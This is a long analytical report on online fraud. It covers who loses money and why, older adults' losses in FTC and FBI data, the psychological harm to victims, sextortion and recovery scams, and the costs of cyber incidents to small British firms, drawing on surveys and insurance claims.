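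A gap of 14% is small enough to be due to reporting habits, since it would disappear if older victims were 14% less likely than younger ones to report the fraud to anyone official. Anderson's surveys found no significant link between age and complaining, but they could easily have missed a difference of that size.

Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion*, a review of earlier research on consumer fraud. They found no compelling support for the common belief that older people are victims more often than others. However, surveys provide little information about people with advanced dementia, who rarely take part in them.

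A lower rate of loss could mean that older adults are better at recognising scams or that fewer scams reach them. Older adults are much less likely than younger adults to report losing money to online shopping fraud, the type of fraud to which Americans of any age most commonly lose money, but they may buy less online. They also report a large number of scams without having lost anything, which could mean that they are good at spotting fraud, receive more scam calls, or are more willing to report a failed attempt. The FTC cannot separate these explanations because nobody counts the scams that people ignore and never mention.

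### How much each victim loses

In 2024, among older adults who reported losing money, the median loss was $900 overall and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over. In 2025, the median stayed at about $900 overall but rose to $2,000 for those aged 80 and over, the highest of any age group.

These medians describe typical cases, but most of the money is lost in a small share of cases with very large losses. Losses above $100,000 made up 5% of older adults' loss reports in 2024 but 68% of the money they lost. In 2025 the figures were 6% and 70%. About 123,000 older adults reported a loss to the FTC in 2025, and 6,769 of them lost more than $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). That group lost around $310,000 each on average, and everyone else about $8,000.

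Older adults were more than twice as likely as younger adults to report a six-figure loss, even though they were less likely to report any loss. Large losses account for most of the recent growth. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older adults reporting a loss under $10,000 rose by 39%, while the number reporting one above $100,000 rose by 351%.

The FBI's figures are higher, with 12,444 older complainants losing more than $100,000 each in 2025. AARP, an advocacy group for Americans aged 50 and over, points out that the FBI's and FTC's data overlap, so the two counts cannot be added together.

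### What share of the total is theirs

People 60 and older make up roughly three in ten American adults. In 2025, the FBI received 201,266 complaints from them, with losses of $7.7 billion. They filed 25% of the complaints that gave an age and bore 46% of the losses in those complaints. Their shares of all complaints and losses were lower, at 20% and 37%, because those totals include about 219,000 complaints, with losses of roughly $4.1 billion, that gave no age.

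The higher share is probably closer to the truth, since some of the people who left out their age must have been over 60, but it assumes that they resembled the people who gave their age. Some of the money also belonged to organisations. Older adults filed 4,566 complaints about business email compromise, with losses of $568 million, and many of them were probably reporting a theft from an employer. If business email compromise is excluded for all ages, older adults' share of losses rises to 49%.

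The FTC's headline figures give a misleadingly low share. Older adults reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, and people of all ages about $16 billion, which suggests that older adults bore 19% of the losses. However, only about 46% of fraud reports gave an age, so the $3 billion leaves out many older victims. In the previous year's report, the FTC also excluded the FBI's complaints from its age figures but not from its overall total. (Its estimates of what older adults really lost in 2025, including unreported losses, run from about $13 billion to $119.5 billion.)

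In 2024 fraud reports to the FTC that gave an age, older adults bore 22% of the total from losses under $1,000, 28% from losses between $1,000 and $10,000, and 43% from losses of $10,000 or more. Younger people therefore bore most of the small losses, and older adults were overrepresented only among the large ones.

### A disputed growth rate

Older adults' losses to online crime rose by 59% in 2025, and their complaints rose by 37%. These increases are from a 2024 baseline of $4.885 billion in losses and 147,127 complaints, as reported by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Some news reports have mistakenly given 37% as the rise in losses. Nearly half of the additional complaints were about phishing, while investment fraud accounted for about 59% of the additional losses.

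The average loss across all complaints rose by 16%, from about $33,200 in 2024 to the FBI's figure of $38,500 in 2025. CyberScoop's 2024 average of $83,000 isn't comparable because it apparently counts only complaints that reported a loss.

### More savings to take

The simplest explanation for older adults' larger losses is that they have more money. Consistent with this, average losses rise throughout working life, as people save. The table divides each age group's 2025 losses in FBI data by its number of complaints, including those that reported no loss.

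| Age | All complaints | Investment fraud | Tech support scams | Romance and similar scams | Government impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | $5,000 | $27,000 | $15,000 | $13,000 | $15,000 |
| 30–39 | $11,000 | $51,000 | $25,000 | $17,000 | $15,000 |
| 40–49 | $18,000 | $84,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $9,000 |
| 50–59 | $29,000 | $137,000 | $51,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| 60 and over | $38,000 | $208,000 | $49,000 | $57,000 | $48,000 |

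The average investment loss rises by at least half from each age group to the next. People in their 50s, few of whom have serious cognitive decline, lose about five times as much per complaint as people in their 20s.

Older Americans also own most of the country's wealth. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) cites Statista figures in which baby boomers, aged about 62 to 80, hold 51% of it and the generation before them another 11%. If people over 60 own about 62% of the wealth and bear 46% of the reported losses, they lose roughly half as much per dollar of wealth as younger people do. The comparison is rough because the age groups don't match exactly, much of the wealth belongs to a small number of very rich households, and some of it is in houses, which are harder to steal than bank balances.

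Savings build up gradually, so they do not fully explain why the table shows losses to government impersonation staying flat until people reach their 60s and then tripling. One possible reason is that Americans can generally withdraw money from retirement accounts without a tax penalty from age 59½, which makes a large sum easier to move at about that age. Criminals posing as FTC staff often tell victims that their retirement accounts are at risk and that they must move the money to protect it.

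### Different types of scam

Older adults fall victim to a different mix of scams than younger adults. In 2024 they were five times as likely to report losing money to a tech support scam, and nearly three times as likely to report losing it to a false prize or lottery. In 2025 they were about four times as likely to report a tech support loss and about twice as likely to report a prize or lottery loss.

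Investment scams cost older adults far more than tech support scams do. Older adults lost $1.06 billion to investment scams in 2025, while tech support scams accounted for $159 million, or about 7%, of the losses they reported to the FTC in 2024. The FTC's 2024 data show that older adults were much less likely than younger people to report losing money to investment scams, but those who fall for one can lose a lifetime's savings.

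In the FBI's data, among complaints with a listed crime type, older adults lost $44,600 on average and people in their 50s lost $33,900. If older adults had lost only as much to each type of crime as people in their 50s did, with their mix of crimes unchanged, their average would have been $32,600, slightly less than the younger group's. The mix of crimes therefore explains none of the gap, at least at the level of the FBI's broad categories; older adults lose more to the same kinds of crime.

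The type of scam matters more for the median loss. Among older adults in 2025, the median was $3,000 for scams that began with a phone call and $599 for those that began on social media. People aged 80 and over lose money to phone scams far more often than to any other kind, and relatives file many of their reports, usually about larger losses. Both facts probably partly explain their higher median.

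### Isolation

A person who lives alone may have nobody to ask whether a caller is genuine, and a lonely person may welcome a stranger's attention. Older adults were 48% more likely than younger adults to report losing money to a romance scam in 2025, which fits this explanation. However, romance and similar scams made up less than 8% of older adults' losses in the FBI's figures, so the loneliness that draws people into these scams cannot account for most of the money older adults lost.

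Isolation could still make other scams more likely to succeed. Researchers cannot test this with complaint databases, which do not record whether a victim lives alone or how often the victim sees friends. Cause and effect are also hard to separate because criminals deliberately isolate their victims. Novak describes a woman in her 70s from Michigan who lost $175,000 to someone posing as the actor Johnny Depp and was told to keep the payments secret from her family. Other criminals coach victims on what to say to bank staff. Victims interviewed after a fraud may therefore have few confidants because of it.

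### Cognitive change

The best evidence on cognitive change comes from a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area, whose participants take annual cognitive tests. In *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2019), Boyle and colleagues gave 935 participants without dementia a short questionnaire about scams. One of its statements was that offers that sound too good to be true usually are. Over an average of about six years of follow-up, 151 participants developed Alzheimer's dementia. Each additional point on the scale, indicating lower scam awareness, was associated with about a 56% higher risk of dementia.

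The link remained after the researchers allowed for participants' cognitive test scores at the start of the study. Among participants who died, those with lower awareness also tended to have more of the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's disease. Poor judgement about scams may therefore be an early sign of the disease, appearing before ordinary tests detect a problem. But the questionnaire measured attitudes and habits and did not record whether anyone had lost money. The researchers also considered it too weak to predict dementia in an individual.

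Yu and colleagues tested behaviour directly in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023). They posed as an invented government agency and contacted 644 older people, averaging about 85 years old, by mail, email and phone. About 69% did not engage, 15% engaged but voiced suspicion, and 16% engaged without voicing any. Those who voiced suspicion had the best cognitive scores, and those who engaged without voicing any had the lowest awareness of scams.

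One in six is a high success rate for a criminal who can make thousands of calls. But the experiment had no younger participants, so it cannot show that age makes people more likely to comply. Its participants were also much older than most people in the "60 and over" category, many of whom still work. Cognitive change probably explains some of the worst losses among people in their 80s and 90s, but it is a poor explanation for a pattern that begins in people's 30s.

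The losses that older adults reported to the FTC rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $3 billion in 2025, as criminals changed how they found victims and collected money. Over the same period, older adults' losses to scams that began on social media grew about twelvefold, losses paid by bank transfer more than tenfold, and losses paid in cryptocurrency more than 27-fold. Savings, loneliness and dementia can't explain the overall rise, because none of them increased fivefold in five years.

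### Losses compared with wealth, income and time

Having more money does not make a loss easier to bear if the fraud takes nearly all of it. The FTC notes that impersonation scams can take all of an older person's life savings, though its figures do not measure how often this happens.

The time left to recover also matters. If a victim spreads a loss L evenly over n years, and savings earn a return r after inflation, the cost per year is

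A = rL ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

The same loss usually takes a larger share of a retired person's income than of a worker's. If savings earn 3% a year, a 45-year-old who loses $100,000 must save an extra $6,700 a year to make it up by the age of 65. A 75-year-old who had planned to spend the money over 15 years must live on $8,400 a year less. If the 45-year-old earns $60,000, the extra saving takes 11% of income. If the 75-year-old has a pension of $24,000 and had expected to spend $32,400 a year by drawing on savings, the loss takes 26% of that budget. The worker may also be able to earn more by taking on extra hours or retiring later. If the retired person lost $310,000, the average six-figure loss among older adults in the FTC's data, they would have about $26,000 a year less to spend.

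The calculation treats all savings as money the victim meant to spend. Some older people would have left much of it to their children, so the heirs bear part of the loss. Others need the money immediately. Novak describes a woman in her 70s from Washington State who lost $63,000 she needed for dental surgery to someone posing as Elon Musk.

### Poorer victims

Older adults bear only 22% of the total money lost in losses under $1,000. The rest falls on younger people, who on average have much less wealth. Someone with $400 in the bank who loses $500 may have to borrow at a high interest rate.

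Some frauds have victims who are short of money. The two payday loan cases in Raval's study together had about 2.1 million victims, very few of whom complained. All had applied for small, expensive loans that borrowers repay from their next wages. The companies' customer records do not show how many victims fell behind on bills because of the fraud.

Older people can also be poor. In July 2025 the FTC sued the operators of the debt-relief programme Accelerated Debt, alleging that they mainly targeted older people, including veterans. According to the complaint, the operators posed as banks and government agencies, falsely promised to cut people's debts by 75% or more, and charged illegal advance fees. The victims of such a scheme are struggling to pay their debts, so the idea that criminals pursue older people for their savings does not apply to them.

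## What does fraud do to victims beyond the money?

Many fraud victims report anxiety, poor sleep, shame and trouble at home, and a few consider suicide. It is harder to tell how much of this the fraud caused, because unhappy or isolated people may be easier to defraud. The best studies follow people from before the fraud until well after it, but few exist.

### Which came first

If depressed people are more likely to fall for scams, victims will have a higher rate of depression than other people even if no scam makes anybody depressed. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed, and that 10% of depressed people and 5% of everyone else fall for a scam in a given year. Of the 55 victims, 10 (18%) were already depressed, compared with 90 (just under 10%) of the other 945 people. Someone who interviewed the group afterwards would find victims almost twice as likely to be depressed.

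People who feel financially vulnerable or have depressive symptoms are probably more likely to be defrauded later. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used a 2018 questionnaire that scored how financially vulnerable Americans felt on a scale from 6 to 18. Among 304 people, each additional point was associated with 62% higher odds of reporting a later fraud, though only 19 people reported one. The paper also cites earlier research in which depressive symptoms predicted fraud over the next four years.

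Weinstock reports in *Mental illness diagnosis raises risk of becoming a victim of crime* that, in a Danish study of more than 2 million people, a psychiatric diagnosis raised the risk of becoming a victim of police-reported crime over the next ten years by 50% for men and 64% for women. Those figures cover all crimes, so the increase for fraud alone could be quite different.

A third factor can also cause both the depression and the fraud. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022), a national survey for AARP, found that fraud victims reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for other respondents. A bereavement, for instance, could leave someone both depressed and less careful with a stranger on the phone.

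### Studies that follow people over time

The strongest evidence comes from Finland. *Household Responses to Phantom Riches*, by Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues, uses administrative records to study investors in a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with money from later ones. Compared with similar people who had not invested, the victims lost an estimated 6% of their income a year. This estimate is the change in the victims' income minus the change in the other group's. To take invented amounts, if the victims' average income fell from €40,000 to €39,000 while the others' rose from €40,000 to €41,400, the estimated loss would be €2,400, or 6%. Because the method compares each group with its own past, any lasting difference between the groups, such as a tendency to depression, largely cancels out.

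Investors' incomes began to fall when they joined the scheme, probably because they expected to be rich and worked less. Their incomes fell further when it collapsed, which the researchers attribute to financial stress. The second fall is more convincing evidence of harm because investors do not choose when a scheme collapses, whereas some may have joined during a crisis that would have cut their income anyway.

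An earlier version of the study, *Scammed and Scarred* (Knupfer, Rantala and Vokata, 2021), traced the fall in income partly to unemployment, absence from work and people leaving the labour force. In the long run, victims lost more in earnings than in the scheme itself. They also went deeper into debt and divorced more often. The records are strong evidence of lasting damage, but only indirect evidence of depression, because they contain no measure of mood.

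The evidence on physical illness is thinner. *Does fraud victimization affect a person's long-term blood pressure?* (Lamar, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used data from the same Chicago study of ageing that linked low scam awareness to dementia. Staff had measured the blood pressure of 1,200 older adults every year for up to 11 years and asked them about fraud. Blood pressure rose after a fraud in men but not in women. Blood pressure readings don't depend on how victims remember feeling, but an effect found in only one sex needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

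*Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and classed only one as longitudinal. That study followed 21,803 people in China and measured trust, not mental illness. Fraud victims later trusted other people less. If Raval is right that low trust discourages complaints, this could make them less likely to report the next fraud.

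### Population surveys

Researchers who interview people only once can still reduce the doubt about whether fraud worsens mental health or poor mental health makes people easier to defraud. *Financial Fraud, Mental Health, and Quality of Life* (Sarriá, Recio and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 4,425 people in Madrid. The researchers asked about health before mentioning fraud, and made sure every fraud was at least four months old, while the mental health questions covered only the previous four weeks. Victims reported worse mental health and quality of life than other residents. However, depression can last for years, and the researchers accept that people already in poor mental health may have been easier targets. In a Chinese survey of 15,322 middle-aged and older people, which Bai and colleagues also reviewed, victims had more symptoms of depression, but the same doubt applies.

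*Scams and Subjective Wellbeing* (2021), by the consumer organisation Which? and the consultancy Simetrica-Jacobs, provides the most useful survey estimate, based on three years of the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Of 17,186 people, 1,094 had suffered a fraud in the previous year. On a scale from 0 to 10, these victims rated their life satisfaction at 7.5 on average, compared with 7.8 for people who had suffered no crime. Adjusting for age, education, social grade and other characteristics reduced the gap to 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31), so nearly half of the original gap seems to reflect these characteristics. The equivalent gap was 0.26 for theft and 0.57 for violent crime.

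Which? argues that fraud largely caused the remaining gap. Victims were less happy and more anxious than non-victims. If this were simply because unhappy people attract more fraud, victims might also be expected to find their lives less worthwhile, but they did not. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a recent setback such as losing a job could lower happiness without making life feel less worthwhile.

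The gap also depended heavily on whether victims got their money back. Those who did not were 0.49 points less satisfied than those who did. Victims with no lasting loss were only 0.09 points below non-victims, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unreimbursed victims were therefore almost 0.6 points below non-victims, about the same gap as for victims of violent crime.

Which? concludes that refunds can largely repair the damage. That may be true, but the victims who were refunded and those who weren't probably suffered different types of fraud. Two-thirds of the victims in the sample had suffered bank or card account fraud, which can happen without any mistake by the customer and which banks usually refund. People tricked into making a payment are less likely to get a refund and have more reason to blame themselves.

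Bai and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that betrayal and manipulation do more psychological harm than the size of the loss. They rely mainly on two Spanish surveys and on interviews with victims. But the amount stolen is a poor measure of hardship, so the weak link between that amount and distress doesn't mean money is unimportant. Both explanations are probably partly right. Card fraud does little lasting harm if the bank refunds the money within days, while a romance scam can hurt badly even if the victim loses little money.

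### Victims who come forward

The most detailed accounts come from victims who volunteer them. For *Invisible Harms*, Skidmore, Halkon and colleagues (2026) invited all 3,424 fraud victims who had contact with two English police forces over 14 weeks to complete a survey, and 311 did. Of these, 92% reported at least one symptom, 45% had difficulty sleeping and 18% reported depression. About 14% said the fraud had affected a relationship. Yet 55% said their symptoms had affected their lives slightly or not at all, and 19% said very much.

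The police survey had no comparison group, and the 9% of victims who replied may have been the worst affected. If none of those who didn't reply were depressed, the depression rate among all 3,424 victims would be 1.6% instead of 18%. The true rate is probably between the two. In the 2019–20 Crime Survey, which used a random sample, only about 5% of fraud victims reported depression and 5% difficulty sleeping.

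Such research is more useful for explaining how the harm arises. Self-blame was one of the strongest themes in Skidmore and colleagues' interviews. One victim spoke to a twin brother every week but never told him about the fraud, expecting him to ask how anyone could be so stupid. Some victims who did tell their families got that reaction. Only 11% of those surveyed had discussed their symptoms with a family doctor, so most of the distress they described would not appear in medical records.

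Shame depends on the type of fraud. The review *Psychological Distress and Interventions for Older Victims of Crime* covers interviews with victims of Robert Maxwell, a British media owner who took money from his companies' pension funds. These victims were angry but did not blame themselves. They had trusted a pension provider, as almost everyone does, whereas victims of authorised payment fraud remember sending the money themselves.

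### Suicide and early death

Yu and colleagues mention in passing that fraud is associated with suicide and early death, but there is little direct evidence on either. Bai and colleagues reviewed a population-based analysis from South Korea that linked fraud to a higher risk of suicide among older adults. Most of the other studies they reviewed were too small to detect such a link. At a baseline rate of 15 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a study that followed 1,000 victims for a year would most likely record none, even if fraud tripled the risk.

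Police and helpline records show that some victims reach a crisis. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, most of whom did not yet know it, and referred 38 (1%) for suicide intervention. Britain's national fraud reporting service flagged 241 calls as a threat to life between January and November 2020, according to Which?'s *Devastating emotional impact of online scams must force government action*. In Skidmore and colleagues' survey, 5% of respondents reported feelings of self-harm and 1.4%, about four people, had harmed themselves. One fraud victim in the area died by suicide during the research. None of these figures has a comparison group, so they cannot show how many deaths fraud causes.

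It is still unknown whether online fraud shortens lives. Research on early death mostly concerns elder mistreatment, a category that includes physical abuse and neglect. In *Elder Mistreatment, Mortality, and Hospital Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries, 2015–2018*, Pappadis, Wood and colleagues (2022) studied 11,023 older patients diagnosed with mistreatment in American hospitals. People ill enough to be in hospital already have a high risk of dying, and mistreatment by a relative or carer differs greatly from a scam by a stranger.

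### Putting a price on lost wellbeing

To compare distress with stolen money, Which? converted the fall in life satisfaction into pounds in three steps:

1. Take an estimate of how much extra income raises life satisfaction. Which? used one from an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical options.
2. Estimate how far life satisfaction falls after a scam, here 0.168 points.
3. Calculate how much extra household income would make up for that fall.

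A common version of the third step assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 10% pay rise has the same effect on rich and poor. If d is the fall in satisfaction, Y is household income and β is the strength of the income effect, the extra income needed is

X = Y(e^(d/β) − 1).

With β = 2 and an income of £28,600, a fall of 0.168 is valued at £2,506, almost exactly the £2,509 per victim that Which? calculated. Victims who lost money lost about £600 on average, so the harm to wellbeing was valued at roughly four times as much. The same formula values the fall of almost 0.6 among unreimbursed victims at around £9,500.

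Even if the method is right, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from £438 to £4,732, and its lower end is below the average loss. The method also assumes that the fraud caused the whole fall in satisfaction and that the fall lasts a year. The estimate depends heavily on β. If income mattered half as much to satisfaction, £2,509 would become about £5,200. And if analysts used each victim's own income, the same unhappiness would be valued at half as much in a household with half the income, which would be a poor basis for deciding whom to protect.

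Adding the £2,509 to the £600 would count some of the harm twice, because distress at losing the money is part of the fall in satisfaction. Which? multiplied the £2,509 by 3.7 million frauds to get a national cost of £9.3 billion a year, with a range from £1.6 billion to £17.5 billion. Cornwell and Watkins instead priced specific harms to health, and their total for emotional harm, lost work and health care was less than £4 billion. The two estimates cover different years, but much of the difference probably comes from the methods. In both estimates, distress is a large part of the cost of fraud.

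### Sextortion

In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish intimate images of the victim unless the victim sends money or more images. The criminal often gets the first images by posing as someone the victim's age who wants a relationship. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025 and referred over 5,700 involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

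| Age | Submissions | Reported losses | Loss per submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,200 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,430 |

People under 20 made 18% of the submissions that gave an age but bore only 3% of the losses. They lost $1.3 million, about as much as 11 average investment fraud complaints to the FBI. Teenagers have little money to take, and a victim who sends more images instead of paying loses no money.

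Even if each of these young people suffered only as much as the average fraud victim in the Which? study, the harm would be worth about £28 million, more than 20 times their reported losses. The figure could be far higher, because a refund cannot remove the threat of publication. The FBI warns that shame and fear often stop victims from reporting, so submissions probably also undercount the victims.

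### Recovery scams

Some criminals return to people who have already lost money. In these recovery scams, they usually promise to retrieve the stolen funds for an upfront fee, which they then keep.

An offer to recover the lost money for a fee can tempt even a sceptical victim. To someone who has lost $100,000, paying $5,000 to get it all back looks worthwhile if the offer seems to have more than a 5% chance of being genuine. For the same fee, the larger the first loss, the less convincing the second criminal has to be. A victim who is ashamed and hopes to replace the money before the family notices is also unlikely to ask relatives for advice, which helps the criminal.

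Records that investigators seized from four American mail fraud operations show that some people are defrauded many times. *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the operations kept victims' names, addresses and ages and noted how often they paid. An earlier analysis of more than 2 million victims, *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021), found that the 10,000 who responded most often had each done so between 82 and 562 times. These scams arrived by post, but online criminals can keep the same kind of list far more cheaply.

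## How much do fraud and intrusion cost small firms?

Most British firms that notice an online attack lose little or nothing to it, but a small minority lose thousands of pounds or more. The best evidence comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Interviewers questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by phone. British statistics classify firms as micro (1 to 9 employees), small (10 to 49), medium (50 to 249) or large (250 or more).

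### What firms notice and what it costs

Over the previous 12 months, 42% of micro firms, 46% of small firms, 65% of medium firms and 69% of large firms had identified a breach or attack. These include minor events, such as a fraudulent email that an employee ignored. About half of the affected businesses had identified only phishing.

Each affected firm estimated the full cost of its most disruptive incident, including staff time.

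| Cost of the worst incident | Micro and small firms | Medium and large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Median | £0 | £30 |
| Middle half of cases | £0 to £190 | £0 to £500 |
| 90th percentile | £1,140 | £2,330 |
| 95th percentile | £4,000 | £10,000 |

Across businesses of all sizes, the middle half of cases cost between £0 and £200. Costs were this low mainly because few attacks succeeded. Only 19% of affected businesses, or about 8% of all businesses, suffered an outcome such as stolen money or lost access to files. Among the micro and small firms that did, the median cost was £560 and the 90th percentile was £10,000. For medium and large firms, the median was £570 but the 90th percentile was £83,600, an estimate based on only 47 firms.

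About 3% of businesses suffered a fraud that began with a breach or attack. Their median cost for the year was £110, and a tenth of them lost £12,000 or more.

### Repeat victims

DSIT also counts cyber crimes, a narrower category that includes a phishing message only if someone responded to it or it was aimed specifically at that organisation. About 19% of businesses had been victims. The median victim suffered three crimes in a year, but the mean was 19, because 5% of victims suffered 100 or more. If victims of 2 to 10 crimes averaged four, and victims of 11 to 99 averaged 30, that 5% suffered more than half of all the crimes.

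Nearly all the repeat crimes were phishing. Businesses that suffered other cyber crimes, such as hacking or ransomware, had a median of one such crime and a mean of two. Most repeat victims also lost nothing, and at least three-quarters of all victims put the combined cost of their cyber crimes at £0.

Receiving more fraudulent messages still increases a firm's risk of a serious loss. If staff fall for one targeted message in 500, a firm that receives three a year has a 0.6% chance of falling for at least one, while a firm that receives 100 has an 18% chance.

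### What the survey misses

Firms can report only the attacks they have found. A five-person firm may not notice a criminal reading its email for a month, and DSIT suggests that weaker monitoring may partly explain why small firms identify fewer attacks. Many firms also do not track what incidents cost them, so the costs they report are rough estimates.

The survey probably misses the worst losses because its sample is small. Around 600,000 micro and small firms identified an incident, and the cost estimates come from 680 of them. The 95th percentile for the cost of a firm's worst incident was £4,000, so about 30,000 firms lost more than that, but the percentile does not show whether they lost £5,000 or £500,000. DSIT stopped publishing mean costs this year, partly because a few extreme answers make them unreliable.

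Firms that closed after an attack could not answer the survey, and badly damaged firms may have declined to. The survey also excludes sole traders, although 4.1 million of the UK's 5.6 million businesses had no employees in 2023, according to official figures in Merchant Savvy's *UK Business Statistics 2024* (2024).

A firm can also lose money when criminals attack one of its customers. In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its business for five weeks. The attack cost an estimated £1.9 billion and affected about 5,000 organisations, according to the *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches by the American telecoms company Verizon. A parts supplier that lost its orders would have had no breach of its own to report.

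### What insurers pay for

Insurance claims capture many of the expensive incidents that surveys can miss, but only at insured firms that made a claim. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses about 70,000 American claims, about 38,000 of them with recorded losses. The insurer Coalition (2026) reports on its own policyholders, and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives those results by firm size. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) pools 10,402 claims, and Carrier Management (2025) reports the study's average costs.

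| Source | Sample | Smaller firms | Largest firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | US claims, 2019–2025 | Median $38,000 (revenue under $25 million) | Median $283,000 (over $250 million) |
| Coalition | 2025 claims from over 100,000 policyholders in the US, Canada, UK, Australia and Germany | Mean $77,000 (under $25 million) | Mean $268,000 (over $100 million) |
| NetDiligence | Claims, 2020–2024 | Mean $264,000 (under $2 billion) | Mean $10.3 million ($2 billion or more) |

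The NetDiligence study's figure for smaller firms is much higher largely because its definition includes bigger companies. Its "SMEs" have an average revenue of $108 million, and a firm that size would typically have several hundred employees and count as large in British statistics. Large companies filed 2% of the claims in the study but accounted for 51% of the insured losses, according to Insurance Insider US's *Large companies make up 2% of cyber claims*.

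Costs have recently risen fastest for the largest firms. The insurer Chubb found that its average claim from firms with revenue of at least $1 billion doubled to about $4.4 million in 2025, while claims from small and medium-sized firms stayed stable (Insurance Journal, 2026).

An average claim of $77,000 is compatible with a median survey cost of £0 because claims are rare. Only 1.21% of Coalition's smaller policyholders claimed in 2025, whereas about 43% of British businesses identified an attack. If the two groups are roughly comparable, only about one in 35 businesses that notice an attack makes a claim. Claims therefore come mostly from the costliest few per cent of incidents, which the survey measures worst. Verizon also leaves out claims on which the insurer paid nothing, for instance because the loss was smaller than the deductible (the amount the policyholder pays first).

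The average loss across all of Coalition's smaller policyholders is about $930 a year (1.21% of $77,000). Most firms could afford that every year. But an uninsured firm may lose nothing for decades and then face the whole cost of an attack at once.

### Losses compared with turnover

Larger firms lose more money per incident, but smaller firms lose more relative to their size. In Verizon's data, the median loss in the smallest group of firms was $38,000, which is at least 0.15% of revenue for any firm in that group. In the largest group, the median was $283,000, which is at most 0.11% of revenue. The gap is wider in the worst cases. Among the smallest firms, the most expensive 10% of claims reached 3% of annual revenue or more, and the most expensive 2.5% exceeded 7%. For larger firms, the threshold for the most expensive 2.5% was under 2%.

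Some costs of an attack do not shrink in proportion to the firm's size. Someone has to find out how the attacker got in and restore the systems, whether the company has ten employees or a thousand. In claims from the smallest firms, response and recovery made up 40% of the known losses, while 29% went to criminals.

These percentages can be converted into pounds for a ten-person British firm. In 2023, firms with 10 to 49 employees had a combined turnover of £669.6 billion and 4.293 million workers, or about £156,000 per worker, according to Merchant Savvy. At that rate, a ten-person firm would turn over £1.56 million a year. With an 8% profit margin, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, it would make about £125,000.

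| Loss before any insurance payment | Share of turnover | Share of a year's profit |
|---|---|---|
| £4,000 (95th percentile of worst incidents at micro and small firms) | 0.3% | 3% |
| £12,000 (90th percentile among firms defrauded after a breach or attack) | 0.8% | 10% |
| £47,000 (threshold for the costliest tenth of small American firms' claims) | 3% | 37% |
| £109,000 (threshold for the costliest 2.5% of those claims) | 7% | 87% |

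A typical 100-person British firm has a turnover of about £21 million. The 95th-percentile cost for medium and large firms, £10,000, is 0.05% of that, compared with 0.3% for the ten-person firm.

Insurance can greatly reduce what a firm ends up paying. Policyholders had no out-of-pocket loss on 64% of the claims Coalition closed in 2025. In Britain, however, only 55% of small firms and 47% of all businesses told DSIT they had any insurance against cyber risks.

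### From a hijacked mailbox to an emptied account

A small firm can lose more to business email compromise than it has in reserve. Suppose the ten-person firm fits out shops, and an employee types the password for a work mailbox into a fake login page. A second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, might stop the criminal, but only 43% of micro firms require one.

The criminal logs in, reads the firm's correspondence without changing anything, and learns that the firm will soon owe a supplier £83,000. When the invoice arrives, the criminal joins the same email conversation, posing as the supplier, and asks for payment to a new account. Verizon points out that such an email contains no malware or malicious link for security software to detect. The bookkeeper recognises the conversation, the job and the amount, and pays.

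The firm had £40,000 in reserve, and a customer had just paid £90,000 towards the job, so the account held £130,000. After the fraud it held £47,000, and the real supplier still wanted £83,000. Even if the firm emptied the account to pay the supplier, it would be £36,000 short and have nothing left for wages.

A single invoice can exceed a firm's reserve because its size depends on the job, while the reserve usually builds up from past profits. Much of the money in a contractor's account is already owed to suppliers, staff and the tax authorities. Earning back a loss takes extra sales equal to the loss divided by the profit margin. Here that is £83,000 ÷ 0.08, or about £1.04 million, equal to eight months' turnover.

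The £83,000 is an average from Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* for payment frauds that began with a compromised mailbox. It covers policyholders of all sizes, and a few large thefts pull it up, so most ten-person firms would probably lose less. In Verizon's American claims, the median total loss from business email compromise was around $55,000. Coalition's lower average of $27,000 for "business email compromise" is not comparable because Coalition counts fraudulent transfers separately.

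Firms that act quickly sometimes get the money back. Coalition recovered $21.8 million for policyholders in 2025, an average of $202,000 each time, which implies about 108 recoveries. Its claims rate suggests that policyholders suffered more than 400 fraudulent transfers that year, so perhaps a quarter of the transfers were at least partly recovered. A firm that recovers nothing bears the loss unless its bank or an insurer covers it.

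Ransomware criminals are less constrained by the size of a firm's invoices and may base their demands on its revenue. Verizon reports a median opening demand of about 1.3% of revenue, which would be £20,000 for the ten-person firm. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) found that 69% of victims did not pay, and that the median payment among those who did was $139,875.

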